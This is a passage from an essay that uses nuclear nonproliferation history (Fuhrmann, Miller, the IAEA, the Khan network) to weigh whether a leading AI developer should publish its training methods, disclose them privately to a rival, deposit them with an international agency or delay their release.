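Governments have decades of experience with releasing nuclear knowledge that has both peaceful and military uses. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed international cooperation on peaceful uses of nuclear energy. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in August 1955, scientists from more than seventy countries presented reactor research, much of which their governments had kept secret. Some of the papers covered separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, which can help with waste or provide material for a bomb.

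India is the case that worries people most. Its first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Indian engineers separated the plutonium with Purex, a chemical process developed in the United States that had become public in the 1950s, so published knowledge contributed to a nuclear explosion. But India also needed the reactor, and we can't tell from this case how much the publication mattered by itself.

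Political scientists have tried to settle the question by studying more countries. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) compiled more than 2,000 agreements from 1950 to 2000 in which one state promised another nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. He found that states receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats.

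Fuhrmann later developed the argument in a book, *Atomic Assistance*. According to the Rising Powers Initiative, the book's cases include American help to Iran from 1957 to 1979, Soviet help to Libya from 1975 to 1986, and French, Italian and Brazilian exports to Iraq from 1975 to 1981. The suppliers wanted better relations with allies or secure supplies of oil, and Fuhrmann argues that they accidentally spread the ability to build nuclear weapons.

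Help from an international agency may not be safer. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reported in 2014 that states receiving technical aid on the nuclear fuel cycle from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were also more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The fuel cycle covers making reactor fuel and treating used fuel, the parts of civil nuclear work closest to making bomb material.

These findings show that help and weapons programmes tend to go together, but the help may not have caused the programmes. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civil assistance, and a supplier may offer more help to a state that it wants as an ally in a dangerous region. An agreement is also a poor measure of what a country learned. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a power reactor.

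The last point comes from *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017), which tested the narrower claim that countries operating or building power reactors were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had such energy programmes without pursuing weapons. Seventeen countries sought weapons from 1954 onwards, and only five of them had an energy programme first. One of the five, Argentina, already had a power reactor running, and scholars dispute whether it ever meant to build a bomb.

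Miller also compared yearly probabilities from 1954 to 2000, counting each country once for each year.

| Situation | Country-years | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |

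The first comparison suggests that reactors make a weapons programme slightly less likely, and the second suggests that they make it more than twice as likely. Neither difference was statistically significant. Miller then controlled for wealth, industry, alliances and other influences. In seven of nine models, energy programmes were associated with a lower chance of seeking weapons, but again no result was significant.

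Multiplying the percentages by the numbers of country-years gives only about 15 weapons programmes begun in the whole period, just one of them in a country with an operating power reactor. One more such case would have raised that group's rate from 0.17% to 0.34% and reversed the first comparison. Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power, but adds that most of the estimated effects are small and negative, which gives no reason to expect that more data would reveal a large danger.

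Miller accepts that nuclear energy programmes make it technically easier to build a bomb, but he thinks politics offsets this. His reasons are that foreign purchases and visible reactors help intelligence agencies notice a weapons programme, and that a country that depends on imported fuel or equipment has more to lose from sanctions. In 1978 the United States began requiring countries that buy its nuclear exports to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, and a group of other suppliers adopted the same condition in 1992.

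A published training method would come with none of these restraints. Anyone could read it without buying anything from the publisher, accepting inspectors or even revealing an interest in the subject. The nearest AI equivalent would be chip sales, which a leader could make conditional on monitoring. Miller's result is therefore more reassuring for a leader that publishes its methods but keeps some control over chips than for one that publishes and lets chips spread freely.

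Fuhrmann's result doesn't apply directly to publication either. He studied help given to particular countries, often involving equipment and training, whereas everyone could read the Geneva papers. A comparison between countries can't easily detect the effect of knowledge that they all received at the same time. Miller also says he did not test whether nuclear know-how in general leads to weapons. He thought such a test would be close to circular, since no country can build a nuclear weapon without that know-how.

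### Telling only the rival

Private disclosure appears to be a counterexample to the argument's fourth premise, that only publication both lets a rival check what the leader has done and stops the leader from reversing it. If a leader sent its code, data recipes and experimental records to its rival, the rival's engineers could read them, try the methods and run a replication test. The leader could not make them forget what they had learned. It would no longer be the only one with the know-how, though the two would still share an advantage over everyone else.

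Private disclosure to a rival is therefore a strong objection to the claim that only publication would work. The rival would struggle to judge whether the leader had held something back, but it would have the same difficulty with publication. Other steps narrower than publication work less well.

| Act | Who can check it | What the recipient can prove to others | How far the knowledge spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
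| Publication | Anyone with the skill and the compute | Everything it received, since others have it too | Everywhere, permanently |
| Private disclosure to the rival | The rival | Little, unless it reveals the material or the leader confirms the transfer | To the rival, and to anyone it tells or who steals from it |
| Disclosure to an international agency | The agency's staff | That the agency received working methods, if people trust the agency | To the staff, and perhaps to their governments |
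| Delayed or staged publication | Nobody until each release, then anyone | Nothing about material still to come | Everywhere, but later |
| Publication of safety methods only | Anyone, for those methods | That the methods work, which says little about the leader's advantage | Everywhere, but with less dangerous material |

Publication still has some advantages over telling the rival alone, one of which is that it makes disputes easier to settle. A rival that wanted more secrets could claim that the leader had sent it worthless material, and the leader could not prove otherwise without revealing the material to a third party. If the leader had published, independent scientists could try the methods and say who was right.

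Many people who once worked for the leader now work elsewhere, and publication would also let them check the release. Some of them would notice if an important technique were missing. They could not check a private package that they never saw. The leader could let a few of them inspect the package under a promise of secrecy, but its rival would have to trust the leader's choice of people.

A private deal might also frighten everyone outside it. If the United States shared its methods with China alone, other countries would face two powers with a joint advantage and have no proof of what they had exchanged. The two countries could announce the exchange and publish a cryptographic commitment to the files, but outsiders still could not tell whether the files contained anything of value.

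The recipient of a private disclosure would have some reason to keep it secret, because passing it on would end its own advantage over third countries, but it might still pass it on. China reportedly gave Pakistan a nuclear weapon design, which then reached Libya through the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. The weapon documents that Libya handed over in 2004 were partly in Chinese. A leader that shared its know-how privately would have to expect a similar leak eventually, but even a few years' delay could matter to people preparing defences.

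Private disclosure fits better than publication with a bargain in which the leader shares discoveries in return for restraint, because only the rival that had promised restraint would receive the know-how. Publication would give the same benefit to companies and states that had promised nothing.

Export law could push a company towards publishing its know-how rather than sharing it with a smaller audience. The US Export Administration Regulations have long excluded most published technology, meaning technology that people can obtain and pass on without restriction. Sending unpublished technology to a foreign company can require a licence, depending on what it is, who will receive it and how they will use it. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export. An American developer might therefore be free to put a training recipe on a public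 website but need permission to send it privately to a laboratory in Beijing.

Exempting published information from export controls makes sense for ordinary science, because a government can't sensibly control a fact that is already in a library. Here it has the odd effect that the widest release may face the fewest legal obstacles. Export controls would be less of an obstacle to a narrower release under an agreement between governments, because Washington could license an exchange it had negotiated. The exemption also doesn't give every developer a right to publish, since Washington could try to prevent publication, for example by classifying work it owned or controlled.

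### An agency in the middle

A leader might prefer to disclose its know-how to an international agency. The agency could run the replication test itself and tell the rival only the unexplained factor, the part of the leader's efficiency that the disclosed methods do not account for. The rival would learn how complete the disclosure seemed, but not the methods themselves.

Disclosing the secrets only to the agency would suit a leader that wanted to demonstrate openness without strengthening its rival, but it would leave a frightened rival almost as far behind as before. The leader would technically have lost exclusivity, because the agency's staff would also know its secrets. But if the agency did not build AI systems or pass the methods on, only the leader would be using them. The 1946 plan avoided this problem by having its agency operate atomic plants as well as receive secrets.

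The agency could instead hold the material as security and give all of it to the rival if the leader broke an agreement. The threat would be credible only if the rival trusted the agency to carry it out under pressure from the leader, which would probably be one of the agency's main sources of money and staff. Because methods go out of date quickly, the agency would also need fresh disclosures every few months.

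The agency would have to prevent its own staff from passing on the know-how. A rival would want its own experts among the testers, since otherwise it would have to trust the agency instead of the leader. Those experts could remember a short algorithmic secret after reading it once. If the agency gave them a large enough role to convince the rival, it might therefore end up disclosing the know-how privately to the rival.

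Brown and Kaplow's finding suggests another reason for care. The IAEA both checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons and helps them with peaceful nuclear work. An AI agency with similar duties would be under pressure to share useful methods with its members, and some members might want those methods for other purposes.

### Publishing later

Delaying publication gives defenders time to prepare, as in the example of the AI system that finds software weaknesses. Computer security researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw privately, then publish the details after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. A leader could similarly give a new training method first to its rival and selected defenders, then to everyone.

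A leader that promised to publish later could change its mind before the date arrived, and it would then have given up nothing. Delayed publication therefore doesn't offer the reassurance that immediate publication does. Staged disclosure has the same weakness before each stage, although the leader can't take back what it has already disclosed.

Cryptography can remove some of the leader's freedom to change its mind. The leader could encrypt its methods, give copies of the file to five institutions in different countries, and split the key among them so that any three could open it together. This way of splitting a key has been known since 1979. The leader could not then stop three determined institutions from releasing the file on the agreed date.

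The arrangement would make a later release harder to prevent, but three institutions could also open the file early. Unless somebody tested the methods before the leader encrypted them, the rival could not tell until the release whether the file held the leader's best work or outdated material.

The right delay depends on how quickly others would discover the methods. A year's delay might give defenders ample warning of a method that nobody else would find for five years, but it would be far too long for one that competitors would find in three months.

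### Sharing only what makes AI safer

The least risky choice would be to publish safety methods and keep everything else secret. A rival could test whether the methods worked, and fewer people could use them to do harm. Publishing them would give the rival evidence that the leader cared about accidents, but the leader would keep the advantage that worried the rival.

Safety methods are also hard to separate from other know-how. In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) studies a nuclear version of the problem. An accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion would threaten everyone, so a state that knows how to prevent one has reason to help even its enemies. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security during the Cold War, but states have not always shared such technology. Ding attributes the difference to the technology's complexity. Experts can explain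 a simple device without much contact, but a complicated one may require long discussions about the weapon it protects, which can reveal sensitive knowledge.

Early permissive action links, locks that prevent people from setting off a weapon without authorisation, were simple enough to share, and the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for them in the early 1960s. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), American officials could do this without compromising information about the weapons themselves. A safety feature built into the explosive parts of a warhead would have been much harder to discuss without compromising such information.

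Bucknall and colleagues describe similar difficulties in AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model more useful as well as better behaved, so a leader that shared it as a safety method would help its rival compete. Tests for whether a model can help make biological or nuclear weapons can contain sensitive information about those weapons. Each side could also use joint work to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both will use.

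They conclude that research on verification and on shared protocols may be among the more suitable subjects for rivals to work on together. Verification research has a nuclear precedent. In the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests, which helped their governments make progress on arms control. AI researchers on rival sides might likewise develop a replication test together and practise it on a fully open model before either side agrees to disclose any secrets.

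### Whether there is a channel for a private exchange

Any private disclosure needs people on both sides who are allowed to talk to each other. American and Chinese academics have many such contacts. By Bucknall and colleagues' count, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although American researchers still wrote most of those papers without foreign co-authors. But much of this work was public anyway, and the academics did not control the leading companies' secrets.

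Official contacts have been far more limited. The two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, their presidents agreed that people, not AI systems, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That agreement does not require either side to explain how it trains its models, and exchanging training methods would be a much larger step.

Even a well-established channel can close, as happened in nuclear security. China and the United States both want to stop terrorists from obtaining nuclear material, and in 2016 they opened a joint training centre outside Beijing. By July 2026, strategic competition had derailed official cooperation on this work, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. That month, NTI and two Chinese organisations brought experts from both countries to the centre for an unofficial dialogue.

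Experts in such a dialogue could discuss how a disclosure might work, but they would have no authority to hand over a company's training code. Governments would have to negotiate recipients, licences and security arrangements, and engineers might need to visit each other for months to pass on tacit knowledge. A leader could publish its code without any of those arrangements, as Kurchatov gave his lecture without waiting for a treaty. So when relations are too poor for a private exchange, publication may be the only form of disclosure the leader can carry out alone.
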